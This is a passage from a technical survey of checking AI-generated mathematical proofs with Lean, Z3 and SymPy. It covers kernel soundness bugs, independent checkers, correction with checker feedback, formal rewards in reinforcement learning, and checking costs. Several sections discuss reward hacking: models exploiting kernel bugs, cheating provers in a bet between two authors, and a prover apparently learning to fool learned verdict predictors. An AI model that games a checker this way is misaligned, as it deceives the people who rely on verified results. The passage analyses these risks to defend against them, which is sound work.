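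This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", as well as hidden contradictions in Lean's logic, but it rests on several assumptions. The set theory has to be consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof triggered it. Other kernels can check the proof too. The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler and runtime needed to run it.

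Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, reduces the compiler and runtime risk. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or its large-number arithmetic is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust. Both kernels would probably accept a false theorem only if each had a separate fault, or if something they share, such as the hardware, had one.

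In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers accepted the proof. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

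A kernel can also stop without accepting or rejecting a proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 stopped because they didn't support one of the proof's data types. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. A checking program should record this kind of stop as inconclusive.

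### Should the kernel do so much?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the Collatz bug reflects a deeper design problem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objects that Lean and Rocq build complicated features, such as recursive data types and functions, into their kernels. Isabelle and the related HOL systems instead start with a few basic rules and construct these features from them. This takes much more work, but mistakes in the constructions can't make the system inconsistent, because the kernel checks every step. The Collatz bug and the two Rocq flaws that Red Hat recorded were in the kind of feature that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel.

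Paulson also sees little value in storing complete proof terms for other programs to check. They use a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. In the Collatz case, nanoda had failed too. But two days after he wrote this, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional bugs from the search with OpenAI. Those bugs show that a second kernel can reject what the first one accepts, although they were found by people looking for bugs, not by someone relying on a wrong proof.

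De Moura counts isolation among the main advantages of proof terms, which allow a kernel to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process. After the Collatz "disproof", some people suggested restricting the programs that can run during a build. He considers this misguided, because an attacker can also tamper with the compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs without relying on the build. He argues that independent kernels still work, because the "disproof" needed a separate bug in each of two programs, but users have to keep both up to date.

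Isabelle's usual design makes this kind of isolation harder. Its theorems are protected values inside a running program, so anyone checking a model's proof has to run the model's script in the same program as the kernel. That is reasonable for a colleague's proof, but with hostile code the sandbox and the programming language's protections matter much more.

The two positions are compatible, since a kernel can be small and also check exported proofs. Lean is moving in this direction. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the right rules. This is close to the work Paulson wants done outside the kernel. Other Lean developers are simplifying the kernel's logic.

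A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness either. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, though he says it has had far fewer than some other systems. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to users who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". Kumar, who wrote the Collatz "disproof", co-authored Candle.

### How much does this risk matter?

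For an honest solution, a kernel bug is a very small risk. Where the developers have published the conditions for a Lean kernel bug described here, triggering it required code that sent unusual material to the kernel, which ordinary proofs have no reason to do. Some of the Rocq flaws needed no such code, but they required strange recursive definitions that a solution to a mathematical problem is unlikely to contain. Human audits of translators showed that bad translations are far more common. Someone checking honest work should therefore read the formal statement and the axiom report before worrying about the kernel.

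The risk is greater with a model trained to get proofs accepted, because training rewards any proof that passes. The model may try thousands of proofs against the same checker, so it could find even a rare flaw, and training would then reinforce its use. A training system needs to block placeholders, added axioms and convenient definitions first, because they are much easier to find than kernel bugs.

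Models can exploit kernel bugs when asked to, but there is little evidence that they do so unasked. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the Collatz "disproof" as a deliberate stunt to promote Kumar's company, so it isn't an example of a model exploiting a bug unasked.

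That post announces a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean users who discuss it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning repeatedly produces models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive place to train them.

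Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will notice. An exploit has to work as exported data, which experts can inspect safely and in many ways. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in a proof with millions of lines.

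Thomas's argument is convincing for a famous theorem, which attracts many expert readers. It is much weaker for training, when a model may produce huge numbers of accepted proofs that nobody reads. Training therefore has to rely on automatic checks. The training system can fix the statement in advance, build each proof in a sandbox, reject unexpected axioms and withhold the reward until at least two independent, up-to-date kernels have accepted the exported proof.

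## How does a model use the verdict?

A system can use a checker's verdict to choose among finished solutions, to help the model correct a solution while it is still working, or to train the model. *Don't Trust: Verify* and *Safe* choose among finished solutions, which can't help if all of them are wrong. Correction and training change what the model writes, so they can lead to right answers that the original solutions didn't contain.

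### What comes back from a failed check

Suppose a solution to the herd problem claims that there are 304 − 180 = 134 camels. Each tool returns something different:

| Tool | Response to the claim |
|---|---|
| Lean | An error at that line: `omega` could not prove the goal |
| Z3 | A counterexample: 124 camels and 56 dromedaries |
| SymPy | The values of the two sides, 124 and 134 |

Z3's counterexample contains the right answer here, because only one pair of numbers matches the head and hump counts. Lean's message doesn't show whether the claim is false or the tactic is too weak. For an unfinished proof, Lean can also show the open goal, which is the claim still to be proved and the facts available for proving it.

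Lean's error messages are often vague. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) counted the errors that a small prover model made on miniF2F. Three messages accounted for more than half of them: "linarith failed to find a contradiction" (from a tactic for linear inequalities), "unknown identifier" and "unsolved goals". They then trained a larger prover to repair its proofs. On hard problems, the `linarith` error disappeared 0.07% of the time, "unsolved goals" 0.34%, and "failed to synthesize" 4%. This last message usually means that Lean couldn't find a structure it needed, such as a way to add two objects. A message seems to help most when the fault is confined to one part of the proof.

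### Correct the proof or start again?

A model that revises a failed proof may succeed because of the checker's feedback or because it gets another try. Finding out whether the feedback helps requires comparing revision with new attempts made without feedback, using the same amount of computing for both.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a prover to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems for which the 32-billion-parameter model found at least one accepted proof:

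| Attempts per problem | No corrections | Up to two corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| 128 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 8,192 | 92.2% | not reported |

Correction scores 0.8 to 2.3 points higher in every row, but a corrected attempt can contain three proofs. With 32 attempts, the correcting model could write up to 96 proofs, and its score falls between those for 64 and 128 fresh proofs. Measured by the number of proofs, correction gained almost nothing. It looks better when measured by tokens, because a corrected attempt was limited to 40,000 tokens in total and a fresh one to 30,000. At the largest budgets, 1,024 corrected attempts solved only one more problem out of 244 than 8,192 fresh ones.

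Lin and colleagues also tested the error messages more directly. They let the model revise up to five times and compared its performance with and without Lean's error messages. Performance dropped significantly without the messages, so the benefit didn't come only from having more tries.

Li and colleagues compared the strategies with the number of proofs held equal. Their model, a retrained version of Goedel-Prover-V2, could write 64 proofs per problem. It could spend them on fresh attempts, on repeatedly correcting one attempt, or on a mixture. In the guided mixture, a second model estimated which failed proofs were worth repairing. These are the numbers of miniF2F problems solved:

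| Difficulty for the original prover | Problems | Fresh attempts | Corrections | Random mixture | Guided mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within 4 attempts | 180 | 180 | 176 | 179 | 180 |
| Solved in 5 to 64 attempts | 26 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Not solved in 64 attempts | 38 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 244 | 204 | 197 | 206 | 212 |

Correction alone did worse than resampling overall, because the model could get stuck repairing a bad start. The guided mixture solved eight more problems than resampling, and six of them were hard. The hard problems were ones the original prover had already failed to solve in 64 fresh attempts, so the definition somewhat favours correction.

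The advantage was much larger on PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems. With 256 proofs per problem, the original prover solved 41 and the guided mixture solved 110. A version trained further on its own successful proofs, without any repairs, solved only 44, so that kind of training doesn't explain the gain. However, the correcting model was also trained on repair plans written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this version was not. The correcting model generated about half as many tokens as the original on PutnamBench, but read over nine times as many. On miniF2F it generated slightly more than the original.

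Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and q the chance that a repair does. If k of the n proofs are fresh attempts, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a correction with probability q. Then n fresh attempts produce at least one valid proof with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and replacing some of them with corrections raises this probability exactly when q is greater than p. Resampling therefore works better on problems that the model often solves on the first attempt, while correction can work better when fresh attempts almost never succeed. This calculation assumes that all failed proofs are equally easy to repair. In practice some are easier than others, so it helps to choose which ones to correct.

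*OProver* (2026), which trains a model to use Lean's messages and similar proofs from a database, also holds the total number of proofs fixed when it compares different numbers of correction rounds. On four of five benchmarks, 16 rounds, the most tested, gave the best results at medium and large budgets. On PutnamBench, eight rounds were better than 16, solving 11.3% of problems rather than 10.7% with 256 proofs per problem. Removing feedback lowers the PutnamBench score from 11.3% to 7.0%, but that comparison does not hold computing equal, because the version without feedback stops after one round.

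More information doesn't always help a model. *Par for the Proof* (2026) had an agent shorten existing Lean proofs. The agent's score depended on how many checks its budget allowed, not on how much information it received.

The equal-budget tests used small provers, so their results may not apply to much stronger systems. Li and colleagues list one such system, Aleph, which used a far larger budget to solve 668 of the 672 problems in a newer version of PutnamBench.

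### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. With a proof assistant, the simplest reward for attempt i is:

- rᵢ = 1 if the checker accepts it
- rᵢ = 0 otherwise

One common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation s:

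Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A problem that nobody can formalize drops out of training, either because it never gets a formal statement or because all its attempts score 0. A problem whose formal statement is false also gets only zeros. Lin and colleagues skip both kinds automatically, because they train only on problems that the current model solves some of the time, but no more than 75% of the time. OProver uses a slightly different reward, giving 0.8 for an accepted proof and another 0.2 if the output also has the right format. A rejected proof gets 0 even if its format is right.

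AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned from this kind of reward. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove 80 million statements that had been translated automatically into Lean, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the model, which could then attempt harder statements. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) explains that AlphaProof kept training this way during the contest, using variants of each problem until it found a solution. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a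 silver medal.

Mistranslation does little harm in AlphaProof's training. If a translated statement differs from the original problem, AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it, and Lean's verdict on the proof is still right. Mistranslation is much more dangerous when a formal proof earns a reward for a solution written in ordinary language, because a wrong solution can then earn the reward through a bad translation.

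### JURY-RL: votes propose, proofs decide

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean to reward ordinary written solutions without an answer key. For each problem:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A pipeline translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, checks the translation's meaning and searches for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
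4. If there is no proof, the result is inconclusive and a fallback formula sets the rewards.

Checking only one answer per problem saves computation. It also gives solutions with the same answer the same reward, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer gets the full reward.

The fallback, called ResZero, is meant to keep the model learning without rewarding an unproved consensus. Let α be the share of solutions with the candidate answer and c a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments. Each of those solutions gets

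−cα + cα²

Every other solution gets

α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here z is the fraction of the *other* non-candidate solutions that give the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z over the non-candidate solutions. The eight rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four solutions give the candidate answer A, three give B and one gives C. For each solution that gives B, z is 2/3, because two of the other three non-candidate solutions also give B. For the solution that gives C, z is 0. The average z over these four non-candidate solutions is 1/2.

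| Answer | Solutions | Reward if Lean proves A | Reward if inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −0.0025 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.0858 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 |

The fallback barely penalizes A. It mainly promotes B, the runner-up, and discourages C, with no evidence that B is right.

This reward scheme can also penalize the correct answer even when most solutions agree on it. If seven solutions give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer and Lean finds no proof, only the wrong answer gets a positive reward. That reward is tiny, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also tiny, so the effect on training is the same as if Lean had proved the wrong answer.

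Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's main results:

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Answer key | 38.7% | 32.0% | 48.4% |
| Answers from a teacher model | 39.1% | 33.2% | 45.6% |
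| Majority vote | 34.9% | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| Judging model | 37.3% | 31.4% | 43.8% |
| JURY-RL | 39.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| JURY-RL, zero reward if inconclusive | 36.1% | 31.1% | 45.7% |
| JURY-RL, majority rewarded if inconclusive | 26.7% | 31.0% | 31.3% |

JURY-RL beat the majority vote and the judging model with all three generators, and came close to training with an answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, it isn't clear whether JURY-RL or the answer key is better, because the answer key is 1.5 points ahead in the paper's main results but 1.5 points behind in another table.

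The last two rows show how much the results depend on how the system treats inconclusive cases. When it rewarded the majority answer despite the missing proof, two of the models finished close to their starting scores. When it gave zero reward instead, the Lean check improved on the plain majority vote by 1.1 points for Qwen3 and 2.5 for Qwen2.5, but slightly lowered Llama's score. The fallback then added between 1.3 and 3.0 points, which for two of the three models was more than Lean's confirmation had contributed.

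The Lean pipeline also made mistakes. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for the judging model. But it accepted only 88.0% of all the right answers, while the judging model accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to steps such as translation, not to Lean's logic.

### Training a reward model on checked steps

Formal tools can also produce training data for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Step labels usually come from people, which is expensive, or from repeated sampling, which estimates a step's quality by how often the model reaches the right answer from there. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used Z3 and Isabelle to label 40,000 steps, half from logic problems and half from formal proofs about school word problems. Models had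 written all these solutions in formal notation, so the labels didn't depend on translating each step from prose.

They then trained two 2024 models on the labels and tested them on ordinary written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the models became much better at telling good steps from bad ones. The score in the table is the chance that a correct step gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The other test was best-of-N with N = 7, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

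| Model | Telling steps apart | Accuracy when choosing from seven solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% → 77.3% | 53.0% → 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9% → 85.8% | 64.8% → 66.2% |

The training carried over to ordinary mathematics, but while error detection improved by ten points, final accuracy rose by less than two. Some scores fell slightly, including Llama's on MATH, from 54.4% to 53.6%. The starting points were also weak, since neither model had been trained as a reward model before.

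The trained Llama model was sometimes too strict. One solution had to find a whole number below 245/45, and the model lowered the score of a step for rounding 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding didn't affect the answer, but a formal tool would reject the equation as written.

A reward model trained this way is also no longer a formal check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that process reward models predict whether a step is right, so a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. The same objection applies to the method in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), where models predict Lean's messages to supply part of the reward. When *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) labels the training data, Z3 can mark a step as bad by itself, and a language model judges the steps that Z3 doesn't reject. The reward model trained on those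 labels still has to predict whether a step is right.

### How formal rewards distort training

Treating inconclusive results as errors can teach a model to avoid good solutions. Suppose a system translates each written solution separately, all eight solutions to a problem are correct, and the checker confirms six but reaches no verdict on the other two. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives the six confirmed solutions an advantage of A = 0.58 and the other two A = −1.73. Training then discourages two correct solutions, perhaps because they used notation that the translator handles badly.

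JURY-RL's shared verdict avoids this problem, and its fallback is one way to handle missing proofs. Another is to try to prove the negation, as AlphaProof and HERMES do, so that "false" and "not proved" become different results. Similarly, Lin and colleagues take the open goals from failed proofs and add both each goal and its negation to their training data as new problems, since an unproved goal may be false.

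Mistranslated statements can also make a dataset look harder than it is. People who examined a sample of the unsolved statements in an earlier Goedel dataset found that more than 80% were mistranslated. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a better translator, which succeeded on 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's. Without better translation, a system that concentrates on its unsolved problems would put much of its effort into bad translations.

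Formal rewards also favour topics that are easy to state and prove in the available library. OProver's collection of 1.77 million Lean statements is 59.5% algebra and 6.8% geometry, while combinatorics, probability, topology and a few other subjects together make up 6.9%. The imbalance partly reflects the public datasets behind the collection, but it can reinforce itself because each newly accepted proof goes back into the training data and the database of examples. The paper doesn't measure how the imbalance affects what the model learns, or test a more balanced collection.

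Easy statements are also a problem because proving a trivial statement earns the same reward as proving a deep one. The risk is greater when a system generates its own problems. Lin and colleagues ask a language model to write harder variants of solved problems and simpler variants of unsolved ones, then call a model again to discard trivial statements. The 75% limit on the success rate removes more easy problems during reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F, but no experiment isolates the effect of these filters.

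Rewarding accepted proofs can make a model repeat the methods that already work. Lin and colleagues found that, late in training, their model succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts. They averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from, which restored some variety. With a suitable weighting, the averaged model solved more problems over many attempts, and the benefit was greater when it could correct its proofs.

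## How fast is a check, and what does it cost?

Someone checking a single solution can wait a minute for the result, but a training run may need millions of results. A check in Lean has five parts: a model translates the claim into Lean, a prover model searches for a proof, Lean starts and loads Mathlib, Lean runs the tactics, and the kernel checks the resulting proof term. Loading Mathlib usually takes most of Lean's time if Lean restarts for every check. If Mathlib stays loaded, generating the translation and the proof is usually the slowest part.

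### Where the time goes

The kernel is the fastest part. De Moura reports that con-leche, the verified Lean kernel, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Mathlib has roughly 400,000 theorems and definitions, so each takes about 2 milliseconds of processor time on average.

Tactics take a little longer. In *Keep the Proof State Live*, Shen and Shi (2026) timed seven common ones on competition problems. Most runs took between a few milliseconds and half a second, but `aesop`, a general search tactic, took several seconds on hard goals.

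Mathlib loads much faster when its files are already in memory. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) gives 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for a warm start and about 29 seconds when Lean has to read the library from disk. Shen and Shi estimate 60 seconds, but they used a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and the loaded library takes up 2 to 4 GB.

Lean proofs can be checked faster on a server that keeps Mathlib loaded. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs and reports a test on 5,000 competition proofs, using an eight-core machine. The median check took 5.14 seconds when Lean started afresh and 1.05 seconds when Mathlib was already loaded, so loading accounted for about four fifths of a typical check that started afresh.

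The time a model takes depends on how much text it generates. If a translator generates 500 tokens and a prover 4,000, both at 100 tokens a second, the translation takes 5 seconds and each proof attempt takes 40, compared with about one second for Lean. A busy server can work on many requests at once, so the cost per check is lower than these waiting times suggest.

### Keeping Mathlib loaded

The simplest way to speed up Lean is to keep a session open. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reusing the Mathlib import saved about 10 seconds per check.

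*Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used server built around this idea. The server splits each Lean file into its import lines and the rest, then looks for an idle Lean process that has already loaded the same imports. If it finds one, that process only has to check the rest of the file. For 9,419 valid proofs on 64 cores, this cut the total time from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds.

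The next table compares this server with AXLE and with starting Lean afresh. The first two rows come from Dos Santos and colleagues, who used Intel Xeon processors in Google's cloud, and the others from Xin and colleagues, who used an Amazon server with 64 GB of memory. The last two columns follow from the reported totals:

| System | Cores | Proofs per second | Core-seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
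| Kimina Lean Server | 8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 64 | 19.8 | 3.2 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| AXLE | 8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| New Lean process for each proof | 8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

Dos Santos and colleagues give an "average verification time" of 0.051 seconds on 64 cores. This is the total time divided by the number of proofs. Each proof occupied a core for about three seconds, so a user would not get a verdict in 0.051 seconds.

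Throughput also varies a lot between machines. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* reports a test of the Kimina server on 10,000 proofs from the same collection, also with 64 workers, that averaged 0.164 seconds per proof, three times as long. That test used AMD processors and retried proofs that ran out of time.

More workers help only while there are free cores. AXLE's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests, from one to eight. With 16 requests on the same eight cores, throughput stayed the same and the median wait rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. *Aristotle* (2025) spreads its Lean work over many machines that have no graphics processors (GPUs). Each request contains everything needed to reconstruct the proof state, so any machine can handle it, and the system can add or remove machines as demand changes.

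In a shared session, one proof can leave something behind that affects the next. AXLE therefore runs every request in its own sandboxed process. Its median check took 0.3 seconds longer than the Kimina server's, but its throughput was only 2% lower.

### Checking only what changed

A model repairing a proof may submit dozens of versions that differ only in the last few lines. In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) avoid rechecking the whole file each time. Their tool, LeanProbe, processes everything before the current theorem once and saves the result. It then checks each new version from that point, which takes milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 seconds for the full file. LeanProbe moves the saved state forward only when Lean accepts a complete theorem. The system still runs an ordinary full build before it accepts the final result.

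*Par for the Proof* uses a similar server to measure shortened proofs. Shen and Shi go further and save the state at each gap in a proof sketch. Trying seven tactics on each of four gaps takes 28 attempts, and an ordinary system may reload Mathlib and reprocess the theorem for each one. With a saved state, the attempts share one copy of Mathlib, and each needs only a few kilobytes of its own.

This made the search 5.6 to 50 times faster on 45 test problems, with a median of 9.7, compared with a full rebuild for every attempt on a laptop with enough memory for only about two builds at once. The gain over a server that already keeps Mathlib loaded would probably be much smaller.

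### The price of a stricter check

Faster checks usually rely on more of the software being correct. AXLE's proof checker rejects placeholders, unexpected axioms and altered statements, but it assumes that everything in the compiled file passed through the kernel normally. Comparator instead reruns the exported proof and the material it depends on through the kernel.

Xin and colleagues compared AXLE and Comparator on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, on a 16-core server. The median time was 0.97 seconds for AXLE, 95.7 seconds for Comparator, and 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify, another strict checker. Comparator also failed to finish 62 requests within ten minutes.

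AXLE and Comparator gave the same verdict on the other 938, but only 58 of those were acceptances, so the comparison could easily have missed a rare kind of false acceptance. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone can deliberately construct a bad proof that passes AXLE's check.

A training system can avoid most of the extra computation by running the fast check first and sending Comparator only the proofs that pass. For these requests, Comparator would have run fewer than 60 times instead of 1,000.

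### What step-by-step checks cost

Checking every step multiplies the work. Safe allows up to 3 translation attempts and 16 proof attempts per step, and each attempt is a query to a language model. Liu and colleagues report an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts, or about eight queries per step. With a limit of eight proof attempts, the average number of proof attempts fell to 2.67, and the prover still proved more than 80% of the statements. They conclude that Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many queries as a reward model that scores each step.

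These averages are hard to reconcile. If fewer than 20% of statements remain unproved after eight attempts, and the prover stops at its first success, allowing eight more attempts can raise the average by at most 1.6 attempts, but the reported difference is 4.3. Perhaps the prover ran its attempts in batches and didn't stop immediately after a success.

At eight queries per step, five solutions of ten steps each need about 400 queries. The steps can run in parallel, so the wait needn't grow as fast as the cost. Liu and colleagues also found that with a weak generator such as Llama 3, it may be better to spend the money on sampling more solutions and scoring them with a cheap reward model.

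HERMES checks only the steps that the generator submits, about 5 per problem on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME'25. Lean has a limit of 60 seconds per proof attempt. If a step's four attempts run one after another and all reach the limit, that step takes four of the 15 minutes allowed for the whole problem.

Ospanov and colleagues found that HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as a single ordinary solution, and four to six times fewer than methods that write five solutions and choose the best. They estimated that its total computation, including the translator and the prover, was up to 80% lower than that of the best-of-five methods. Writing one solution instead of five saves 80% by itself, so the result mainly shows that the checks added little to the models' computation. The estimate excludes the processor time that Lean used.

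Best-of-N can be more accurate than HERMES when the generator is small. On MATH-500, two scoring methods exceeded 92% accuracy when choosing among 20 or more solutions from Qwen3-8B, compared with 91.2% for HERMES, but they used about 28 times as many tokens. One of the two, an upgraded version of Safe, also uses Lean. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a small model's solutions vary more in quality, so choosing among them helps more. With DeepSeek-V3.1, even 60 solutions brought no significant improvement.

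The extra tokens would have been more useful for running HERMES itself. Running HERMES five times with Qwen3-8B and using a reward model to select the best solution gave 94.6% and used roughly five times as many tokens as a single run.

### SymPy and Z3

SymPy needs no prover model and has no large library of theorems to load. Elimelech and colleagues measured 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per equation, so one core can check about 40 equations a second. A model generating 100 tokens a second produces two or three tokens in the time one check takes.

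The checks run on CPUs while the model continues on a GPU, so a passed check causes no delay. A failed check meant deleting only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, so most of the extra tokens came from redoing the faulty steps.

These times are for comparing values at sample points. Symbolic simplification can take much longer, and the length of the expression doesn't reliably predict how long. SymPy's `simplify` has no built-in time limit, so a checking program should run it in a separate process and stop that process if it runs too long.

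Z3 usually solves small linear problems, such as the one about the herd of camels, in milliseconds, but a query with quantifiers or with polynomials in several unknowns may take minutes or never finish. Z3's `timeout` option sets a limit in milliseconds, after which the solver returns "unknown".

Elimelech and colleagues' system ignores any check that runs out of time, so a timeout does no harm there.

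### How a time limit causes false rejections

A training system often has to turn an unfinished check into a reward, and the usual choice is zero. The team behind *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* measured what this does to correct proofs. Of 24,576 proof attempts, 870 reached the 60-second limit. The researchers checked those again with a limit of ten minutes:

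| Result after ten minutes | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Valid | 463 |
| Invalid | 334 |
| Still undecided | 73 |

More than half of the proofs that ran out of time were valid. Giving zero reward to every proof that timed out rejected only about 3% of all the valid proofs in the sample, but the valid proofs it rejected were all slow to check.

The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter prover twice, once with a 60-second limit and once with a 13-second limit. The shorter limit cut the time for scoring a batch from about 420 seconds to 90, but the trained model solved 59.8% of miniF2F problems on its first attempt, compared with 62.4% under the longer limit. With only one training run per limit, part of the difference in scores could be chance.

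Whether a proof finishes within a limit set in seconds also depends on how busy the machine is, so the same proof may pass one day and fail the next. Lean can instead limit "heartbeats", a count based on how much memory a proof allocates, which varies much less between runs. The default limit of 200,000 is more than enough for ordinary work. The project in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* never had to raise it in 59,340 lines of Lean.

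### A training budget

The following example uses assumed numbers. Suppose each training step has 512 problems, the model writes 16 solutions to each, and a check takes 20 core-seconds on average:

- 512 × 16 = 8,192 solutions
- 8,192 × 20 = 163,840 core-seconds
- 163,840 ÷ 512 cores = 320 seconds

With only 64 cores, the checks would take about 43 minutes. Both figures assume that the work divides evenly among the cores.

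A few very slow checks can account for much of the average. Suppose 95% of the checks take 10 seconds and 5% take 210 seconds, which also gives an average of 20. A 60-second limit lowers the average to 12.5 seconds and the time on 512 cores from 320 seconds to 200. However, the slowest 5% of checks then end without a verdict, including any that were checking correct solutions.

Slow checks also limit how much extra cores help, because a batch can't finish before its slowest check. In the Lean feedback study, going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%.

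Leaving GPUs idle during checking can cost more than the checking itself. If a core costs $0.05 an hour and a GPU $2, the 163,840 core-seconds cost about $2.30 per training step, while 64 GPUs standing idle for the 320 seconds would cost about $11.40. At these prices it makes sense to rent more cores until the slowest checks determine how long the GPUs wait.

Another remedy is to start checking each solution as soon as the model finishes it. If writing all the solutions takes 600 seconds and they arrive at a steady rate, about 273 cores can check them as they arrive. Training then waits only for the last few checks, whereas collecting all the solutions first adds the full 320 seconds of checking to every step.

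The Lean feedback team used a smaller batch, but scoring its 1,024 proofs on 64 workers still took 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, or 40%. That is about 26 worker-seconds per proof, including time when some workers were idle.

In one system, two language models running on GPUs predicted Lean's verdicts while Lean checked the same proofs. The predictions were ready after about 90 seconds. The system kept the verdicts Lean had reached by then, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by 31%, and the trained prover's first-attempt success rate was 62.2%, almost exactly the same as without predictions.

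The predictions became less reliable as training went on. The share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%. It reached 74.1% with one weaker predictor and 99.6% with another, which suggests that the prover was learning to exploit them.

Training the two predictors took about 728 GPU-hours. They saved about 0.73 GPU-hours per step, so they need roughly 1,000 steps to save as much compute as their training used. The team has published them, so later users don't have to train their own. But the predictors are less useful to groups with many more processor cores, such as the Kimina-Prover team, which used 640 cores for checking during training, ten times as many as this team had workers.

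## Can research-length proofs be checked this way?

Proof assistants checked some very long proofs before language models could help, but people had to write the formal versions. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that Georges Gonthier's team spent more than six years formalizing the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups. In August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

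### From years to days

Hales, who led the Kepler project, lists these milestones:
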